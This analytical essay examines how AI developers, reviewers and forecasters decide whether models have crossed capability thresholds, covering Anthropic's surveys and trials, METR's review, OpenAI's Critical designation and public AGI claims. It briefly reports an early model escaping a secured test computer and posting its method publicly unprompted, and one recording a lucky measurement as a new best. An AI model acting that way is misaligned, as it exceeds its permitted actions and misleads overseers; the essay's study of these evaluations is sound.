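People who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, but the trial was far too small to distinguish that ratio from 2. Ten people used Opus 4.5, eleven were in its control group, and Anthropic gave no confidence interval for the ratio. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.6.

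The trials also differed in length. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, so Anthropic compared each group with its own control group. Anthropic first reported the average score for the Opus 4.5 group as 0.668 and later as 0.61. If the control group's score stayed the same, the lower figure reduces the ratio between the two groups' scores to about 1.8, which is no higher than the ratio for Opus 4.

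The apparent trend reversed with Opus 4.6. Its users averaged 0.52 and made more critical failures than users of Opus 4.5, although Anthropic found Opus 4.6 better overall on its biology tests. The Opus 4.6 users had one day less, which may explain part of the difference, and chance could explain the rest. The trial is too noisy to measure the gains from one release to the next.

From February 2026, Anthropic also used a stricter cutoff, looking for fewer than 1.8 critical failures instead of 4.5. It had consulted experts and concluded that the lower figure better reflected the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out such a plan. Two months later, participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have been an important signal under the original cutoff but was well above the new one.

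The change is defensible because Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that it might revise the line, and it announced the new one before its staff began using Mythos Preview widely. Even the best plan written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. But someone who followed only the verdicts would have read that every model fell short, although one of them would have crossed the line if Anthropic had not changed it.

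Anthropic tracked its models' scores on questions about unusual biological engineering. Sonnet 4.5 scored 49%, Opus 4.5 scored 52% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. The company declined to treat the results as strongly ruling out that a threshold had been crossed, because judging models by whether they are much better than earlier ones can have a "frog-boiling effect" that hides when a threshold is crossed.

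Yet a trial of Mythos Preview in April had the same weakness. Ten biologists used the model to draft scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Anthropic would have counted the result as notable only if graders found a plan that was credible, owed a lot to the model and was distinguishable from the work of earlier models. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the third condition may never be met. This did not affect the April result, because no plan met the other conditions either.

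### A survey of 16 employees

By early 2026, Anthropic was running out of tests for automated research. Its AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A low enough score on a set of research tasks would show that a model had not reached the threshold. On one set with a cutoff of 0.6, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Both had also passed the cutoffs on most of the other tasks.

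On a task to speed up a piece of code, Opus 4.6's result depended on the harness. With the standard harness, its best attempt made the code run 190 times as fast, just below what Anthropic thought an expert could achieve in eight hours. With an experimental harness, it reached 427 times, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic thought would take an expert 40 hours.

Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

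Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

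In the survey, staff also said that the model lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans in response to new information, and lost track of context in large bodies of code. Anthropic separately reviewed internal use and found many real tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A list of such failures is better evidence than a vote, because a reader can judge whether an entry-level researcher's job requires those tasks.

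Anthropic's survey of 18 people about Opus 4.5 isn't comparable to its later survey about Opus 4.6. Most of the earlier group came from the company's 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, and they spent more than two hours testing the model. The later group was deliberately broader. Anthropic had also set a rule in advance for Opus 4.5, which it didn't do for Opus 4.6. It would rule out the capability only if fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold.

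Anthropic admitted that its case for concluding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it expected a model to cross soon. It therefore did most of what a crossing would have required. Opus 4.6 already had the necessary security, and Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the work it was given. METR (2026) reviewed the report in March. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every more capable frontier model. Anthropic explained that this would let it comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

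### An outside review

METR also spent about seven weeks examining a related claim in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Their most damaging objection is that the survey's lowest option, "unlikely", covered every probability below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who each thought it was 1%, although only the 1% estimates would support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

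The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then followed up only with staff whose answers implied a higher risk. Even without any pressure, if some people on both sides had misread the question, contacting only the five could lower the count but never raise it. METR rated this as a minor issue because it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

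One of the five never answered the question, so METR (2026) objected in the first version of its review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It would have been more accurate to say that, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from the updated version.

Better wording might not be enough. METR doubts that staff can judge how AI affects their own work, because developers in its earlier trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR doubts even more that people can predict what a model they have hardly used could do with better tools.

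METR also questioned whether the conclusion followed from the survey. If AI carried out every experiment and people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously even though no researcher's job was fully automated. METR also objected that Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought it probably would, but that the claim needed evidence.

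METR was persuaded that the risk was very low mostly by evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. With only the original report to rely on, METR's reviewers would probably have disagreed with it.

That evidence was much weaker when Anthropic had to decide. Months of harmless public use can confirm that a release was safe, but a developer can get this evidence only by releasing the model and risking harm. If the release were unsafe, the developer would learn this from the harm it caused.

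Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, a power METR hopes to remove in future, but the company allowed it to be published without redactions even though it was critical. Outside review also isn't yet routine. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but didn't.

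### Mythos Preview and a higher threshold

By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and judged it under version 3 of its policy, which replaced the threshold based on an entry-level researcher. A model crosses the new threshold if it can substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it automates research enough to dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

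The second alternative addresses METR's point that progress could speed up before full automation. The first is much harder to meet than the old threshold. A model that could do every entry-level researcher's job but no senior researcher's would have crossed the old threshold but might not cross the new one. Anthropic dealt with the risk of sabotage separately, under a broader threshold that it thinks several earlier models had already crossed. Verdicts on "automated research" from before and after February 2026 are therefore about different things.

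Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, still asking whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't talk to them this time.

If those were five different people, 28% of the respondents gave a worrying answer about Mythos Preview, compared with 31% in the first round for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was far more capable by almost every other measure, so the surveys probably can't detect even a large difference between models. This isn't surprising, since they had 16 or 18 respondents and the question and mix of staff changed each time.

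Anthropic based its verdict on Mythos Preview mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to staff and watched how they used the model. It tried to support that judgement with examples. In one, a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best, which a competent researcher wouldn't do. But when outside testers gave the model an unpublished research problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do the same work.

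Examples like these can show that a model differs from a human researcher, but they don't necessarily show that it is less useful. A model might make strange mistakes every day and still double the pace of research if its successes take few resources and someone catches the mistakes. Anthropic had also measured an upward bend in its models' scores and attributed the bend to human research. It concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

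The vaguest decision concerned Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help" a team with expert backing cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this wording already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such teams more productive in general. It argued that it had meant a major step, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording.

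Anthropic tested this reading of the threshold. More than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. If at least a third of them, and no fewer than three, had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a sign that the threshold had been crossed. The median rating was 2, two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. The result is clear on Anthropic's scale, and the test is a good way to make a vague threshold usable. It would be more convincing if the company had settled what the threshold meant before it had a model that fit the literal wording.

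The same wording caused difficulty again in June. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

### A measure of research led by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a research automation index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index should be harder to dispute than a yes-or-no survey. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

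Such an index can show change well before a threshold is reached, whereas answers to a question about replacing researchers barely changed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a new version of the rater might rate more generously. The company could check for this as it would with a human reviewer, by having the new rater rate old tasks again.

The share of work that Claude leads is also little guide to how much it speeds up research. Suppose research consists of tasks that must be done one after another, and Claude leads tasks that used to take 26% of the time. Even if it finished them instantly, the remaining tasks would still take 74% of the original time, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to lead half the work and finish it instantly. In practice, Claude also helps with work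 that people lead, so the actual speedup could be larger.

The threshold concerns the pace of progress, and METR's later estimate of a near doubling is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had reached it.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra before confirming that the model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, the company had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, as a precaution. On 7 August, it said that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

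Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the declaration. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities.

The precaution put stricter controls in place 25 days before OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. That is a modest gain, but if the company had waited for certainty, its staff would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls. Both dates mark when OpenAI made a decision, not when Astra became Critical, and the model may have had the capability for some time before the first decision.

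Anthropic had taken a similar step in April without any threshold. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. This was the company's most restrictive release decision to that point, and Anthropic said its policy hadn't required it. The policy had never included a threshold for cyberattacks, because the company was unsure whether a single attack could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

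A threshold is still useful when a company would prefer not to act, because outsiders can hold the company to it. No published commitment required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, so outsiders would have had none to cite if it had decided not to.

### What precautions gain and cost

A precautionary trigger lets a developer act on the chance that a threshold has been crossed instead of waiting for proof. How large that chance has to be depends on how bad each possible error would be. If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. This is another reason Anthropic's survey was inadequate. Its lowest answer was "below 50%", so Anthropic couldn't tell from the responses whether the chance was above or below 2%.

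The burden of added safeguards seems to affect how readily developers take precautions. For automated research, Opus 4.6 already had the security that a crossing would have required, so the precaution required little more from Anthropic than a report. For biology, Anthropic wrote that it could rule out a crossing less clearly than it would have liked and that it had "a substantial degree of uncertainty". But a crossing would have required stronger safeguards than the model had, and Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

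The evidence may explain the difference, since participants in the virology trial still failed in several critical ways. But a company that takes precautions only when they are cheap would have made the same two decisions, and two decisions are too few to tell which explanation is right. It would help if developers stated in advance how much doubt triggers each set of safeguards, including the expensive ones.

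Safeguards also burden other people. Filters that block help with cyberattacks can obstruct researchers defending the same systems, as Anthropic acknowledged when it strengthened its protections for Opus 4.6. If a company applies a precaution to every later model and never checks whether it was necessary, those burdens continue indefinitely.

A precaution can also come too late. Anthropic reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving it to staff for general use, and later admitted that it hadn't known how much risk the early versions posed. In one test, an early version was asked to escape from a secured computer. It did so and also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. A trigger tied only to public release would not have covered the weeks when this happened.

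Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to find out whether it needed them. Anthropic says that if it has already applied the measures a crossing would require, it may analyse whether the threshold was crossed in less detail, because the answer matters less to the overall risk. This is sensible for a single release, but a company also uses the analysis to learn how close it is to the next threshold and whether its tests still work.

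That knowledge matters most when the safeguards take a long time to build. For models that dramatically accelerate AI research, version 2 of Anthropic's policy called for at least enough security to stop a state from stealing them. Building that security takes longer than the few weeks a company needs to write a report. The company would have to start while its tests could still rule out the capability, and by February 2026 most of Anthropic's tests no longer could.

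## Claims that AGI has arrived, expert panels and forecasting questions

The developers in the last section wrote down their thresholds, even if they later changed them. People who announce that AGI has arrived usually haven't said what would count as AGI, so their claims are hard to prove or disprove. Forecasters and economists have more practice at turning vaguely defined events into questions that someone can settle.

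### What each claim offered as evidence

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Drawing on a statement that a group of psychologists signed in 1994, they defined intelligence as a general ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. They tested an early version of the model on a wide range of tasks, such as writing code to draw a unicorn and explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

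The paper also reported that GPT-4 planned poorly and couldn't learn from experience, two abilities included in the definition. Outsiders couldn't repeat the trials exactly because the early version wasn't public. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI. Even so, readers could compare the evidence with a stated definition, which they can't do with most later claims.

Brockman made a looser claim about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people would one day date AGI's creation to about that time, and perhaps to Astra. His main evidence was that Astra can use a computer for tasks such as filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person. He also cited its score on ARC-AGI-3.

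OpenAI president Greg Brockman told Stratechery that the company had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all" (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Brockman's claim as historical. It can only be checked in retrospect, and no test result this year could refute it.

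In another interview, summarised in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman gave a more testable description of AGI. He predicted it within a couple of years and said it would still be uneven, but with a high "floor" on almost any intellectual task people do with a computer. OpenAI's own results for Astra don't show such a floor. AGI Society lists scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work through a command line. Those scores would be more informative next to the scores of skilled people on the same tasks.

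A few days after the release, Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". He is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies trying to build AGI. AGI Society points out that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

Elon Musk went further on 22 November, posting that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcoming people to the singularity. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses the best human minds at virtually everything, and the singularity is a hypothetical point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technological change. Musk named no model and gave no evidence in the post, according to El Cronista (2026). But he was replying to a joke about the Riemann Hypothesis, and the day before he had called the new proof a feat of superintelligence.

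Elon Musk had already announced the singularity that summer. He then cited AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, attributed one of the hacks to poor isolation of the test system rather than to a technological tipping point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim a few weeks after Musk. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports Gary Marcus's objection that none of the executives had defined what they meant.

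Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk's November post with examples of what AI still can't do. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his reply. He wrote that there are no "level 5" self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. He also wrote that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

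Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry passengers. The first reply is fair, because the 20 hours leave out everything a teenager has already learned about the world. The second misses LeCun's point, because Level 5 means driving anywhere in any conditions that a person could handle, and existing services operate in limited areas. His examples are a good argument against claims of superintelligence in the usual sense, which covers nearly everything people do, but they have little bearing on definitions of AGI that include only work done on a computer.

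### How far anyone has verified the mathematics

The Riemann proof is unusually good evidence because people can check it without trusting Anthropic. The 1859 hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function closely related to the prime numbers all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. He didn't publish a version for people to read because the machine-generated draft was more than 250,000 pages long, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

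Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to confirm that the statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. A day after the release, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, a library of theorems in Lean, certified both the proof and the statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the proof's main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. It also says the verified result extends to one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not to every broader version of the hypothesis.

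According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, this is as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now. Mathematicians still have to understand the proof, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the institute requires publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute therefore couldn't award the prize before late 2028, even if everyone were sure that the proof is correct.

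None of this verifies Musk's claim. The checks show the proof is right, but not that Claude could have found it alone or that it does comparable work elsewhere. Alpöge directed the search over about six weeks and built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, although he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can easily reject failed attempts.

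A second mathematical result appeared within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times describes it as a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. As of 10 September, AGI Society considered the proof still open to independent scrutiny. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it, so even if it is correct, it isn't direct evidence about Astra. Adding up the best results of several systems can make any one of them look more general than it is.

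### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 comes without instructions, so an agent has to explore each environment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its actions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, obtained both scores on the day of Astra's release. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's own features.

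In these environments, an agent may need something on its fiftieth move that it worked out on its fifth. The adapter keeps that reasoning available and condenses long histories. Since the model and the date were the same, the harness caused the 37-point gap. Plotting the two scores as successive results would show progress that did not happen.

The lower score is better for comparing Astra with rival models tested on the standard harness, while the higher one is a better estimate of what Astra can do with proper equipment. Bauschard notes that people also rely on notebooks and calculators, so it isn't obvious that a machine should have to manage without its tools. Brockman similarly argues that it doesn't matter whether a system remembers through changes to the model or by writing notes, as long as it can learn and adapt.

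That is reasonable if the same software helps with other long tasks. Evaluators could test this by comparing the two harnesses on ordinary office work.

Neither score shows that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that. Like the rule-out tests in the last section, the benchmark can show that a system falls short, but not that it has crossed the threshold. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems.

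ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. In May, LeCun had argued that real intelligence appears when a system solves new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). This result is some evidence of that ability, though only in small artificial worlds. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers invention the main remaining gap, and Bauschard reports that the next version of the benchmark will focus on it.

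### Tests that people proposed in advance

AGI Society compared Astra with many tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Some are conversational, such as Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Others are physical or practical. The coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the employment test requires a machine to be able to do the jobs that people are paid for.

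The comparison found that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody had directly tested Astra for several of the proposed abilities. For the imitation game, it cited evidence from earlier GPT models. This is reasonable because a newer model can probably do what its predecessors did, but it means part of the case for Astra rests on evidence about other systems.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra hasn't reached AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition shows only that nobody can establish whether Astra is AGI. A definite answer requires choosing a test first.

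In 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks for a bet that depends on whether AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, they regard eight successes as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, and Marcus cited the list in his reply to Huang.

The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Another is translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to that task, but one proof doesn't show that a system can translate arbitrary ones.

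Allowing two failures makes the test much less sensitive to a single weakness. If a system had an independent 80% chance of passing each task, it would pass at least eight of ten about 68% of the time, but all ten only 11% of the time. However, three of the tasks require Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level scientific discoveries. A system that passed only the other seven would fail, though few people could do any of these three. Judges would also have to decide what counts as Pulitzer-level, so the list moves some of the vagueness into individual tasks without removing it.

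In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes One Useful Thing, defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He then looked for failures and judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition. He called it "Jagged AGI" because its abilities are uneven.

When Mollick asked the model to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and planned a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, using public records from 201 local governments. He would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before the model tried to run the business, so he learned much more about its ability to plan than its ability to carry out a plan.

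A research task had a similar result. The model found a question about company registration fees, collected the data and wrote a paper that Mollick thought was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper was 182 pages long because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. It was told to register its methods in advance but didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. No human has fully checked the findings.

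These are one person's trials of tasks he chose, and he knew which model he was using. They are still more useful than Huang's announcement, because Mollick describes failures as well as successes. The failures suggest why the model can look like AGI in one report and fall short in another. It did most parts of the research well and a few badly, so a reader who counts the good parts will reach a different verdict from an editor who needs a publishable paper.

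### Turning a vague line into a question with an answer

Forecasters can't score a prediction about AGI unless they agree on what would make it come true. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, asks when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The question requires one system to meet four conditions:

| Condition | Difficulty in settling it |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The Loebner contest no longer runs, so someone has to decide which other test is equivalent |
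| Score at least 90% on WinoGrande or a similar test of common sense | GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, but developers now seldom report results on such an old benchmark |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | The system may have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, which outsiders can hardly check |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Developers have little commercial reason to test their main models on it |

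The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so bundling four specialised programs together is not enough.

Current models could probably meet most of these conditions. In 2023, GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who talked to GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time. But GPT-4's result doesn't satisfy the limit on training data, and a five-minute conversation may not be demanding enough for the first condition.

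A question that requires every condition to be met resolves only when the last one is. Suppose a system already met three of the four, and each year there was a 10% chance that someone would run the video-game test and succeed. The median wait would be more than six and a half years, even if AI improved enormously. An agent that can learn ARC-AGI-3's environments might well manage *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the question can't resolve until someone tries it and publishes the result.

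Forecasters are therefore predicting testing and publication as well as ability. On 26 July 2026, the median date from about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus was 23 August 2028. A forecaster who thought that AI was already weakly general could have given the same date.

Metaculus also has a harder question about the first "general AI system", whose median on the same day was October 2032. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, score highly on a wide range of exam questions and programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The robotics requirement could easily be the last to be met. If so, some of the four years between the two medians reflect expected progress in robotics, not in the kind of work that Brockman and Mollick were describing.

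### Letting a panel decide

A forecasting question can instead leave experts to judge later whether AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asks when most members of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

A panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the question was written, and it doesn't have to wait for someone to run a particular test, such as playing an old video game. It can also decide that a test no longer measures what its designers intended. But "every occupation" is another requirement that depends on the slowest case, and panellists may disagree about whether to overlook a single exception. A majority rule also makes a gradual change in opinion look sudden. If the share of panellists who accept that AGI exists rises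 from 48% to 52%, the answer changes even though only a few people changed their minds.

In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

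These dates are earlier than the experts' overall forecasts would be, because they assume that the panel will agree this century. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, which is half of the 80% chance of agreement this century. For that expert, the chance would not reach 50% until some years later.

The Metaculus median of 2028 is for passing four fixed tests, which is much easier than outperforming top professionals in every office job, the event for which the panel's median is 2050. The 22-year gap therefore doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree. All of these medians predate Astra's release and the Riemann proof, so they don't reflect either event.

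OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it.

That plan appears to have been abandoned. Bauschard, citing TechCrunch, reports that Brockman acknowledged in September 2026 that the contract's AGI trigger no longer exists. Stratechery's interviewer also told Brockman he thought the term was finally out of the agreement. Without the trigger, the panel has nothing to verify under the contract. Brockman could welcome everyone to the AGI era without starting a review or changing what OpenAI owed Microsoft. When the trigger was in place, the same statement might have led to a costly dispute.

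### Changed beliefs and changed readings

A forecaster might move the expected date of AGI two years earlier because they changed what counts as AGI, not because AI progressed faster than they expected. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said in May that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He doesn't call them AGI now because they can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder.

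Standards can also loosen. Musser describes how AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, such as a victory at chess or Go, to preserve the distinction. The leading companies now try to remove it. Others have kept their standard and think AI met it long ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

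When a panel will settle a forecasting question about AGI, the forecaster has to judge both whether AI will meet the written definition and whether the panel will accept this in time. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will meet the definition by 2030, and a 50% chance that the panel will accept this by then if it does. If the panel never declares AGI too early, the chance of a positive verdict by 2030 is 20%. If the forecaster later raises that 20% to 30%, the reason could be that AI now seems 60% likely to meet the definition, or that the panel now seems 75% likely to accept it if it does.

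The final figure is the same in both cases, so researchers have to ask about the two parts separately. They could also ask forecasters at regular intervals how likely it is that the same old model, such as GPT-4, already meets the definition. If the estimates rise, the forecasters have either changed how they read the definition or learned something new about that model.

On Metaculus, forecasts for each condition would help in the same way. If the expected date for the whole question became a year earlier while the dates for the four conditions did not change, the likely cause would be a more lenient reading of the rules. For instance, an announcement that a five-minute Turing test was good enough could immediately make the expected date earlier without any change in AI.

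### How economists date a recession

Economists have decades of experience judging whether a vague threshold has been crossed. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit organisation, decides when recessions begin and end. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months.

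The committee weighs several monthly measures, including employment, income, consumer spending and industrial production, without a fixed formula. It considers how deep, widespread and long the decline is, and an extreme result on one criterion can partly make up for a weak one on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because the fall was so deep and widespread.

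The committee also waits until it is confident, which can take more than a year:

| Turning point | Date | Announcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of recession | December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
| End of recession | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |
| Start of recession | February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months |
| End of recession | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 months |

The 2020 recession was already over when the committee announced that it had started. Its verdicts are useful to historians and researchers, but a government that waited for them would often act too late.

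The economist Claudia Sahm designed a faster rule in 2019. It signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average in the previous year. Anyone can calculate it on the day the figures come out. By the spring of 2008, the rule would have signalled the recession that began in December 2007, more than six months before the committee announced it.

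In July 2024, the rule indicated a recession because unemployment had averaged about 4.13% over three months, 0.53 points above the low of 3.6%. But the economy kept growing, and the committee never declared a recession. Sahm had doubted the signal at the time. Unemployment had risen partly because immigration and other changes had brought more people into the labour market, whereas in a typical recession it rises mainly because employers cut jobs.

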